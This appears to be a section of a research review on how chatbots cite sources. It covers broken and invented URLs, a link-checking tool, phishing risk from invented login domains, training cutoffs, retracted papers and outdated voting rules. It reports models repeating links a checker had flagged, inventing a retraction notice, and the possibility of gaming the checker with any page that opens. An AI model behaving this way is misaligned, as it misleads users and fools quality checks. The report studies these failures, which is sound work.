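Technical decisions can change the rates too. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's URLs and blocked many of the automatic requests. Rao and colleagues counted all Reddit links as working because the ones they checked individually opened. If they had counted them all as failures, GPT-5.1's failure rate would have risen from 8.5% to 26.7%.

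### Letting the chatbot check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a free tool called urlhealth, which classifies each URL as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. It checks the archive only when a website returns a 404 "not found" error. URLs that return other errors are classified as unknown.

They then gave three models 435 of the expert questions and let them use the tool. A model could write an answer, check its links, replace any bad ones and check again. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search and check links within the same turn. Google's interface did not allow this, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links afterwards.

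| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links in final answers with the tool | Unknown, as a share of all URLs proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

Broken links here are those that are dead or probably invented. The tool clearly helped, but the final broken-link rates are too low because they leave out the unknown URLs. When the researchers opened 600 unknown URLs from their earlier data in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead here, including the unknown URLs would add one to two percentage points to each model's rate.

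The study also reports broken URLs as a share of all the URLs each model proposed when using the tool. That share was 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, because Claude's rate is higher in its final answers than among all the URLs it proposed. By either measure, the rate of broken URLs is far lower with the tool than without it.

The comparison may exaggerate the improvement because it compares a long list of search results with a shorter list of chosen links. In the full set of expert questions, GPT-5.1 had 46.4 URLs per question, taken from its search records, but it proposed 11.1 with the tool.

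A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, benefited less. In an early trial, it called the tool but kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of checking. In the end, 7.5% of its links were still broken, including 48 that the tool classified as invented. A developer could avoid this by having a program remove flagged links instead of relying on the model to do it.

The tool can't check whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, so a model that replaced every bad link with any page that opens would get a perfect score.

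### Why website companies report lower rates

Ahrefs and SE Ranking sell software that helps websites attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. Both have published research on broken links. They found much lower rates than Rao and colleagues, but they counted only missing pages and did not try to separate dead URLs from invented ones. They also measured Google's links, which provide a baseline for ordinary link rot.

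In a study for Ahrefs, *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?*, Law (2025) ran two tests. The first used visits to real websites and counted a page as missing if its title contained "404" or "not found". The second used links that chatbots had cited, whether or not anyone clicked them. In a study for SE Ranking, *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*, Deda (2025) put 100,000 questions to ChatGPT and checked the links in its answers.

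| Test | ChatGPT | Google search results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, links that people clicked | 1.01% | 0.15% | 0.86 points |
| Ahrefs, links in answers | 2.38% | 0.84% | 1.54 points |
| SE Ranking, links in answers | 1.22% | 0.65% | 0.57 points |

The last column would estimate how many links ChatGPT invented if its links had died at the same rate as Google's. But ChatGPT may also reproduce old links that have since stopped working, so some of the difference could come from extra dead links.

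Other chatbots were closer to Google's baseline of 0.84% in the second Ahrefs test, where 0.87% of Perplexity's links and 0.86% of Gemini's led to missing pages. Law suggests that both use Google's search index and so inherit its dead pages. Gemini's rate is far below the 13.3% that Rao and colleagues found for its deep research agent, but the two products have different tasks.

The second Ahrefs test could easily miss invented URLs, because Law could check only pages in the company's database of the web, and a page that never existed is unlikely to be there. The database lacked 38% of ChatGPT's links, compared with 33% of Google's. If the extra five percentage points were all invented URLs, the total would be close to the rates that Rao and colleagues found for OpenAI's search chatbots. This is speculative, because the database also lacked 53% of Gemini's links, presumably for other reasons.

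SE Ranking's study did not have this gap. Deda checked every link except the 9% that returned code 403, and still found only 1.22% missing. So the gap in the Ahrefs database is probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

Differences in the products and questions are a more likely explanation. The companies studied the ordinary ChatGPT service, while Rao and colleagues used search models for developers and deep research agents. Deda's questions resembled detailed web searches, while the research tasks asked for long reports on specialised subjects. Rao and colleagues also counted timeouts and server errors as failures, and their archive test could label real pages as invented.

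Both companies also found invented URLs on their own websites. On the Ahrefs blog, the most visited ones had addresses such as "internal-links" and "newsletter", which were plausible because Ahrefs writes about links and has a newsletter. SE Ranking found that ChatGPT had sent visitors to about 70 missing pages on the company's website over three months. Other websites linked to about 20 of these pages, so some of the false addresses had spread beyond the chatbot.

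Law advises website owners to redirect popular invented addresses to suitable pages. This helps visitors, but it also turns the invented addresses into working links, which future tests will count as correct.

### False login addresses

A false link to a bank can cost a reader money as well as time. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test of this risk by Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud. Researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. A typical prompt said that the user had lost a bookmark and needed the login page.

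The models gave 131 different website names, which belonged to 97 domains. A domain is the part of an address that somebody registers, so several website names can share one.

| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active website | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Therefore, 34% of the domains did not belong to the brands. Netcraft also applies this percentage to the 131 website names, although the detailed figures are for the 97 domains. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) repeats the percentage for the 131 names.

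Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could end up on a website that the brand doesn't own. The test doesn't support this, because Netcraft counted each domain only once. If a model gives a bank's correct domain in 98 of 100 answers and a different wrong one in each of the other two, two thirds of the domains are wrong but only 2% of the answers are. Netcraft did not publish the share of answers that were wrong.

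Even a rare error could be useful to criminals. If a chatbot keeps giving an address that nobody has registered, a criminal can buy the domain and set up a copy of a real website there to collect visitors' passwords, a form of phishing. The invented address would then pass a test that only checks whether the page opens.

Netcraft says that regional banks, credit unions and other smaller brands had worse results than global companies, and suggests that these smaller brands appear less often in training data. It also says that buying every likely false domain is impractical because models can keep producing new ones.

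Netcraft also found a live product that linked to an existing phishing page rather than inventing an address. When a user asked the search chatbot Perplexity for the login page of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, its top link was a fake page on Google's free website service. Perplexity had ranked this page above the bank's own website.

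## Requests for recent work and the training cutoff

References to recent papers, like URLs, are hard for chatbots to produce from memory, partly because few texts repeat them. In the memory task of Naser's ten-model audit, the models hallucinated 74.1% of the references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for classics. All ten models did worse on recent work, by margins ranging from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

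Both rates are well above the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, which probably also covers the easier selection task, and both include corrupted references.

### What the two prompts asked for

The prompt for recent work asked for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)" in a topic. The other prompt asked for "the most important and influential papers" and gave no dates, so a model could cite papers from any year.

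The prompts therefore differed in how much choice they left as well as in how recent the papers had to be. A model asked for any important papers can cite the ones it has memorised best, and any limit on the years rules some of those out. A prompt for papers from 1990 to 1995 would have shown how much of the gap comes from the limit itself, but Naser did not include one.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. Many recent papers appear as a preprint one year and a journal article the next, and a reference loses 20 of its 100 points if the year is wrong. Naser reports this comparison only at the strict pass mark, so we can't tell how many of the extra failures were near matches.

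Zhao and colleagues found an even larger effect. They asked four models to write a paragraph with five references on each of 144 questions, then repeated the request with a strict range of publication years. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years. The table gives the share of references that their program could match to a real paper.

| Model | No limit on years | Recent years only |
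|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% |

GPT-4o gave 720 references with recent dates, and the program confirmed only about 14 of them. The share of Claude's references with no close match rose from 15.7% to 34.7%. When the researchers combined all their restrictions, Claude's confirmed share was 10.6%, only slightly lower than with the limit on years alone, so that limit caused most of the drop.

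At most 2.6% of any model's references were dated outside the requested range, so a reader who checked only the dates would have found almost nothing wrong. This experiment can't separate the effect of asking for recent work from the effect of asking for a narrow range of dates either, because none of the ranges covered an older period.

### Missing papers and thinly covered papers

Papers that came out after a model's training cutoff are missing from its training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the models in Naser's audit, came out in 2024, so it can't have learned about any paper from 2025. Naser still asked for work from that year in the prompt for recent work.

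Papers published shortly before the cutoff are in the training data, but few texts mention them yet. Other researchers need time to read a paper, cite it and discuss it in reviews, lecture notes and blog posts, and their own papers take months to appear.

An invented example shows how large this second effect can be. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025, and a typical paper gets 2 mentions in the year it comes out, 8 the next year and 20 every year after that.

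| Year of publication | Mentions in the training data |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 190 |
| 2020 | 90 |
| 2022 | 50 |
| 2023 | 30 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 |

These papers may all turn out to be equally important, but the 2015 paper appears in the training data 95 times as often as the 2025 one. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, those from 2020 to 2025 have an average of 42 mentions each. A model that needs 100 mentions to learn a reference reliably would not reliably learn any of them.

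Most of Naser's 2020–2025 range probably falls before the models' cutoffs, so thin coverage of recent papers in the training data likely explains more of the gap than missing papers do. Thin coverage would also explain why GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged new papers far more often than old ones in Kim and colleagues' test.

With a newer model, the dates in the table move forward but the pattern stays the same. Claude Fable 5.1, which has a training cutoff of June 2026, may have been trained on papers from early 2026, but hardly anyone had cited them by then.

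Naser also found that hallucinated references had slightly more recent dates than real ones, with an average age of 10.5 years compared with 11.7. Naser suggests that models overuse recent years when they invent references. But prompts for recent work could produce this difference on their own, because they call for recent dates and lead to more hallucinations.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a single cutoff for each model. Google, for example, gives August 2024 for Gemma 3. Outsiders may find such dates hard to confirm. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a model's training data can't include anything later than its release, but that even the release date is a less reliable guide for models available only through a company's service.

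A single date can also hide large differences between sources. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, looked for a model's "effective cutoff" for a source, meaning the date of the version that the model knows best. They measured this with perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = (1 ÷ P(text))^(1/n)

Here P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Text that a model has seen many times tends to have low perplexity.

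The method has three steps:

1. Collect 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. But the model's knowledge best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

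Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. These old versions came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. A new crawl still collects many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs missed many, sometimes because two copies differed only in spacing. The old versions therefore accumulated, while the March 2023 version of an article typically appeared once.

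Three older models had no such gap. Their training data included three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, and their effective cutoff was also March 2020. A version of Pythia, one of these models, was trained without the extra copies and had an earlier effective cutoff.

The method also gave the expected date for articles from the *New York Times*. Models whose web data ended in 2020 predicted articles published after early 2020 less well. Newspapers rarely rewrite old stories, so fewer outdated versions of a news article exist alongside the current one.

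A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still contain later information. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 articles too. But if a fact has changed and most copies in the training data give the old version, the model is more likely to give the old version. Cheng and colleagues give the example of somebody who asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, without realising that its information on the tax code dates from 2022.

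The models in the study are now old, and the researchers could not check whether their results hold for models with secret training data. Developers may have become better at removing outdated copies since then.

### Real papers that journals have retracted

Outdated copies matter little for an ordinary paper, because its title and authors don't change, but they matter more when the status of a source changes. A journal may retract (withdraw) a paper because of serious errors or misconduct, a government may replace a law, or a medical society may update a guideline. A reference to the old source can still be correct in every detail, so it would count as a success in the audits by Naser and by Zhao and colleagues.

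In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. All of the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs.

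| Model | Retracted papers identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 | 12% |

All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses at these rates would have agreed on fewer than one, so the right answers were not lucky guesses. But even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it usually gave a wrong or vague reason. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data.

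The test may underestimate the models' knowledge of retractions. Prompted to answer "from its title and abstract", they often replied that nothing in the text indicated a retraction. They may have followed the instruction literally instead of drawing on what they had learned.

Still, there is good reason to expect such errors. A famous paper may collect hundreds of citations before its retraction, and only a few later texts report the retraction. The training data then contain many texts that treat the paper as sound, just as the RedPajama training data contained many outdated copies of Wikipedia. Thelwall's experiment does not test this explanation.

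Thelwall also gave the models the titles and abstracts of 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, and they wrongly called a paper retracted in only 28 of about 48,800 usable answers. But retractions are so rare that even this low rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones. If journals had retracted 1,000 of a million papers, a model with the average rates in these tests would identify about 150 of them and wrongly flag about 570 other papers, so only about one in five of its warnings would be right.

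Some of the false warnings included fabricated references. For one sound paper from the journal *Fractal and Fractional*, a model wrote a full retraction notice and attributed it to a different journal. The notice alleged plagiarism and listed three papers that the authors had supposedly copied.

Chatbots that people use online did better, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five retracted very recently. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

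| Tool | All five answers right | Listed the paper without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 papers | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last column covers the first two questions, which don't mention the paper. This column probably matters most in practice, because a person who asks for an overview has no reason to suspect a retraction. But a tool also scores well in this column if its search misses the paper.

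The three tools at the bottom are made for research. The design Tay describes for tools such as Consensus prevents fabricated references, but these tools can't flag a retraction that the database doesn't record. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of the research tools rely on databases that aren't updated often enough.

The scoring was strict, so an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. When the researchers asked Consensus the questions twice, its answers changed enough to alter the score on a quarter of them.

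*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions about retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it failed to find them.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

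Voting rules in the United States vary by state, and often by county, and can change between elections. A chatbot can therefore give someone a deadline that was right two years ago but has since changed, and that person could miss the chance to vote.

Working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the test for the US public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example about the day of the election or a required step.

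Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Assuming all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features) were wrong about 7% of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

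Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI's reply seems to concern a separate test, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates.

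The published rates combine outdated answers with answers that were never right, so it's impossible to tell from them how many errors came from old information. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, checked specifically whether answers were up to date. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), it collected 2,400 answers from six models about ten states, including some it chose because their rules had recently changed. In a short notice about the results, ISD (2026) says the leading chatbots often gave "outdated, unclear and inaccurate" answers.

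Chatbots seem to struggle more with very new information in general. The commentary *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* cites a Forum AI test in which chatbots made errors on 26% of prompts about lasting topics and 44% of prompts about breaking news. Early news reports contradict each other, so old training data may not be the only cause.

### What a web search can fix

A search can find a paper or a rule that is newer than the model's training data. It can also find a retraction notice that the model failed to learn. Thelwall's collection of 34,070 sound papers also turned out to contain three retracted ones, whose titles began with "RETRACTED". When the models received the full text of these three papers, they reported the retraction in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that models usually report a retraction when the text they are given states it.

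A search tool helps only if the model uses it, and *LLMLagBench* notes that a model may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. "Who won yesterday's election?" obviously calls for a search, but "How many days before an election do I have to register?" looks like a question about a fixed rule, so a model may answer it from memory.

The search may also return an old page. A guide to the last election can match a question about deadlines as well as a guide to the next one, and it has had two years to attract links, which many search engines treat as a sign of quality. Copies of retracted papers from before the retraction also remain online without a warning, so a chatbot that reads one may not find out that the paper was retracted.

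Developers can avoid some of these problems by connecting the chatbot to a source that somebody keeps up to date. OpenAI said in an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now drew on voting information from Democracy Works. This organisation compiles deadlines, polling places and other requirements with state and local officials, and watches for changes until the election. The seven-chatbot test took place in the same month, so some of ChatGPT's answers may predate the change.

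## Why references from memory lean towards open-access and famous works

Most of the real papers that models name from memory are famous, and most are free to read online. In Naser's audit of ten models, between 77.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 91.8% (GPT-5-mini) of confirmed references were open access, compared with an estimated 50% to 55% of all published research. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

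One explanation is that training data contain more free papers than paywalled ones, so models learn the free ones better. But famous papers may be more likely to have a free copy, so a model that favoured only famous papers would seem to favour free ones too. The evidence that models favour famous papers is much stronger than the evidence that free access has an effect of its own.

### GPT-4o compared with human authors

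Naser's citation counts partly reflect the prompts, which asked for important or significant papers, so even a perfect answer would consist mostly of highly cited ones.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, instead asked GPT-4o to suggest relevant references for 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. They gave it each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper had, without searching. GPT-4o produced 274,497 references, and a program matched 116,939 (43%) to records in SciSciNet, a large database of publications. The share stayed between 40% and 50% regardless of when the original paper came out.

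About 90% of these real references were among the 10% most-cited papers in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%. The human authors' references were in the top 1% less than half as often. Comparing against human authors' references is fairer than Naser's comparison, because human authors also prefer famous papers to average ones.

The way researchers check references could exaggerate the difference. If a model gets an obscure paper's title wrong, the reference counts as unmatched, which leaves mostly famous papers among the matches. To allow for this, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's correct references for each paper with an equal number of the paper's most-cited human references. GPT-4o's references still had more citations, so the difference didn't arise only because GPT-4o produced the same lists as the human authors and got the obscure entries wrong.

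Only 8.8% of GPT-4o's real references appeared in the original reference list of the paper in question, so it was not reproducing those lists. It often gave the same reference for different papers, and 28.7% of its real references came up for more than one of the 10,000. It also tended to cite papers with short titles and one to three authors, which are easier to reproduce without error.

An earlier study by the same team, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, found the same preference in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

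### What a paywall hides from training data

Developers get much of their text from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. *Analyse de l'impact des restrictions d'accès à l'information scientifique* (Viseur, 2025) reviews published descriptions of the resulting collections. One of these, Common Crawl, made up about 60% of the training data for GPT-3. C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, draws heavily on news sites and on open-access publishers such as PLOS and Frontiers. The Pile, a public collection for training language models, takes 14.4% of its text from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and 9.0% from the preprint server arXiv. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish such breakdowns for their current models.

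A paywall usually hides an article's text but not its title, authors or abstract. For example, S2ORC, a collection of research papers for language software, began with 81.1 million papers but had the full text of only 8.1 million. For most of the others, it had the abstract, reference list and bibliographic details.

Those details are all a model needs to write a correct reference, and they appear in many places outside the paywall. Every openly available paper that cites the article repeats them. The authors may have posted a free preprint, which usually has the same or a similar title. Wikipedia also cites many articles from prestigious journals, including paywalled ones.

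Suppose the training data include half of the papers that cite an article, and a free copy of the article adds five more mentions of its title. An article with 1,000 citations then has 500 mentions if it is paywalled and 505 if it is free. For an article with 10 citations, the free copy doubles the mentions from 5 to 10. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that free access should help models recall obscure papers much more than famous ones, even though the papers models recall are mostly famous.

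Free full text might still help in a way this count leaves out. It gives the model many more passages about the paper's subject, which could make the model more likely to cite the paper when somebody asks about a topic the title and abstract don't mention.

### How repetition helps a model remember

A paper's citation count gives a rough idea of how often the training data repeat its details. Niimi compared GPT-4.1's references with the true records on a similarity scale where 1 means essentially identical. Similarity was about 0.2 higher for each tenfold increase in citations. Niimi estimates that GPT-4.1 began to shift from inventing details to recalling them at around 90 citations, and needed about 1,200 for near-exact recall.

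If other models behave similarly, this would explain much of Naser's result. The median paper in Naser's fields has 50 to 100 citations, so a model would only be starting to learn its details. The confirmed references have medians of 359 to 1,133 citations, so a model would have learned their details much better. But Niimi tested only one model, which chose the papers itself.

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, found a much weaker relationship when they chose the papers themselves. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The rank correlation between how well models answered questions about a paper and how many citations it had by May 2026 was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

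Several features of this test would weaken the correlation. The papers were new when developers trained the models, so many of the citations came too late to affect the training data. Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, and the sample question about titles includes the correct title, so a model could answer it without remembering anything. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (weights), and small models may remember few recent papers.

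The correlation was stronger for 2024 papers (0.19) than for 2023 papers (0.06), although the 2024 papers had hardly any citations when training ended. Shen and colleagues suggest that papers which later become influential are discussed online early, and that models learn from this discussion. Citation counts may therefore be a poor measure of how often a new paper appears in training data, even if they work better for older papers.

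Memory may not be the only reason that models concentrate on a few papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers to cite, with visible signs of status, such as citation counts, removed. Every model still cited a few papers far more often than random selection would have, and repeatedly ignored others. Experts who received the same papers for 53 of the prompts showed no comparable pattern. The models could still have recognised papers, so memory may play a part, but they may also share a preference for certain titles or kinds of content.

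In either case, the effect could reinforce itself. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of researchers and papers to attract more credit because they are already famous. If authors copy references from chatbots, the most-cited papers will gain more citations, which will then appear in the training data of later models.

### Problems with the open-access baseline

Naser's 77.3% to 91.8% can't be compared directly with the baseline of 50% to 55%, because the two figures describe very different sets of papers.

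Many of the confirmed references probably came from the lists in the audit's selection task, not from the models' memories. The rough correction used earlier for hallucination rates implies that the models copied between 41% and 75% of all confirmed references from these lists. For GPT-5-mini, the share could be up to 96%. If the lists contained mostly open-access papers, GPT-5-mini's 91.8% is weak evidence of what the model produces from memory.

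Naser also points out that the most accurate models had the highest open-access shares, and suggests that they may draw more heavily on free literature in their training data. Naser accepts that this correlation does not establish a cause. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which had the two highest shares, also gave the fewest references, so selected papers probably make up an unusually large part of their results.

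The baseline covers all research, while a quarter of the audit's topics concerned AI, where most papers have a free version. The models also made the fewest errors on AI topics. If they gave equal numbers of references in all four fields, AI would supply about 30% of the confirmed ones. If 95% of AI papers were free, compared with 55% in the other three fields, about 67% of a model's confirmed references would be free even without a bias towards free papers. That would explain a large part of the gap for Haiku 4.5 but less of it for most other models.

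Naser took each paper's open-access status from OpenAlex, which counts a work as open access if anyone can read the full text online without paying or logging in. An article in a subscription journal therefore qualifies if its authors have put a copy on a preprint server or a university website. Famous papers may be more likely to have such a copy, because more people want to read them and large funders often require one. The status also dates from when Naser looked it up, so a paper listed as open access may not have been free when a crawler visited.

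A stricter definition gives a different baseline. Delta Think's *How much content can AI legally exploit?* used OpenAlex data to examine the licences of journal articles from 2023. Just under half had no open licence, but these include "bronze" articles, which publishers let anyone read but not reuse, so more than half of all the articles were free to read. The share is probably lower for older articles, and Naser's confirmed references were 11.7 years old on average. Adjusting for age would make the models' preference for free papers look stronger, while adjusting for field and fame would make it look weaker.

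### Separating access from fame

The journals that GPT-4o named give some evidence that fame matters more than open access. In the study by Algaba and colleagues, PLOS ONE, where every article is free, was one of the ten journals that human authors cited most. It wasn't in the top ten for GPT-4o's real references, but *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were. These prestigious journals have traditionally charged for access. The evidence is limited because many of their older articles are now free too, and because PLOS ONE publishes a very large number of papers, most of which are not famous.

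Hybrid journals, which publish both free and paywalled articles, would allow a better test. Researchers could pair an article that was free from the start with one that had no free copy anywhere, matching them by journal, year, subject and approximate citation count. They could then describe each article to a model and ask for the reference. If the model recalled the free articles more often, that would be evidence that access affects recall.

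The pairs should include articles with few citations, because any effect is likely to be largest for them. Even then, authors with more funding may pay for open access more often and also promote their work more. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a model with public training data and counting how often each article appears in that data. This would also show whether free articles are easier to recall only because more pages mention them.

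### Free papers and peer review

The free papers that chatbots favour may still be peer-reviewed. Cancer Research UK's *Why we won't be funding open access publishing any more* (2026) notes that most of the growth in open access has been in hybrid journals, where free articles normally go through the same review as paywalled ones.

Preprints are free and usually unreviewed when they first appear, but many pass review later. Viseur cites a study of computer science preprints on arXiv that found published versions of nearly 80% of them. A study of biomedical preprints found that they reported methods and results almost as well as journal articles did. arXiv does not apply strict peer review, as Viseur says. Viseur says the same of PubMed Central, but it mostly contains articles from peer-reviewed journals.

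The main concern is "predatory" journals, which charge authors to publish but do little or no genuine peer review. Their articles are typically free, so a crawler can easily collect them. We can't tell from a high share of open-access references whether a model is citing these journals, *PLOS ONE* or free copies of papers from *Nature*.

### Which journals block AI crawlers

Viseur investigated whether publishers' restrictions on crawlers might fill training data with weaker research. Websites can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Viseur collected these files from thousands of journal websites and looked for rules against three crawler names: OpenAI's GPTBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, and Google-Extended, which websites can use to opt out of AI training by Google.

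The predatory journals came from a list by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. The other journals came from a Norwegian register, which puts those that meet basic academic standards in level 1 and the best in level 2. Level 0 contains everything else, including popular magazines and some predatory journals. The last row covers the web domains that host the most journals. Most of these domains belong to large publishers.

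| Websites | Block GPTBot | Block Google-Extended | Block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory journals | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 0 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Level 1 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Level 2 | 27.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Largest domains | 48.4% | 32.3% | 19.4% |

Better journals block AI crawlers more. For comparison, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025. News sites follow a similar pattern to journals. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

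But some open-access journals block crawlers too. Among websites in the Directory of Open Access Journals, which lists open-access journals that meet its quality standards, 9.4% blocked GPTBot, slightly more than the 7.5% for all non-predatory journals. The row for the largest domains covers only 31 sites, and its percentages correspond to 15, 10 and 6 of them.

Viseur warns of a "validation bias", in which poorly reviewed work takes up too much of the training data. The concern is reasonable, but the study measures crawling permissions, not what developers collected or what models cite. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, and a website can block crawlers by other means. Beall's list has also had no updates since 2017. The study counts each website once, although a large publisher's site may hold millions of articles and a predatory journal's only a few hundred.

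The results from Algaba and colleagues show no sign of such a bias, because GPT-4o strongly favoured prestigious journals. But these results can't rule it out for newer models. OpenAI announced GPTBot in the summer of 2023, and GPT-4o's training data ended that October, so most of the blocking came too late to affect that model. Even for newer models, if a website blocks crawlers now, its articles remain in older crawls and their titles remain in other papers' reference lists.

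### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Publishers that block crawlers may still sell their articles to AI companies. HKUST Library's *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to AI* reports deals by Taylor & Francis and Wiley, with Microsoft among the buyers. Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs* quotes a December 2024 *Nature* report that counted confirmed or planned deals with six major academic publishers and said others were probably secret. Logue's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) had recorded more than 90 public deals by June 2026, but it covers all professional information markets, not only academic publishing.

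Paywalled work may also have reached training data without a licence. In May 2026, Elsevier, four other publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta. According to Authors Alliance's *Surprise* (2026), they accuse Meta of copying works through file-sharing torrents and datasets taken from the web. Fortune (2026) reports that the works include journal articles and that Meta promised to fight the case "aggressively".

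Elsevier, two other publishers and Turow then sued Google in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC*. According to SCC Online's *Publishers, Author Scott Turow File Class Action Against Google* (2026), they allege that Google misused books and articles it had obtained through services such as Google Books and Google Scholar. If these allegations are true, whether a work is free or paywalled is a weaker guide to what these companies' models were trained on than one would infer from the robots.txt files.

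Lawsuits may also lead to more licences. Horizons' *Researchers don’t want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier* notes that a settlement could let Meta train on Elsevier's content.

The deals show which publishers have sold access, but not whether models cite those publishers more often as a result. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* lists unresolved questions about such deals, including whether a model's output will link to its sources. Licensing full text may have little effect on references from memory, because a well-known paywalled article's title and authors were already available in many other places.

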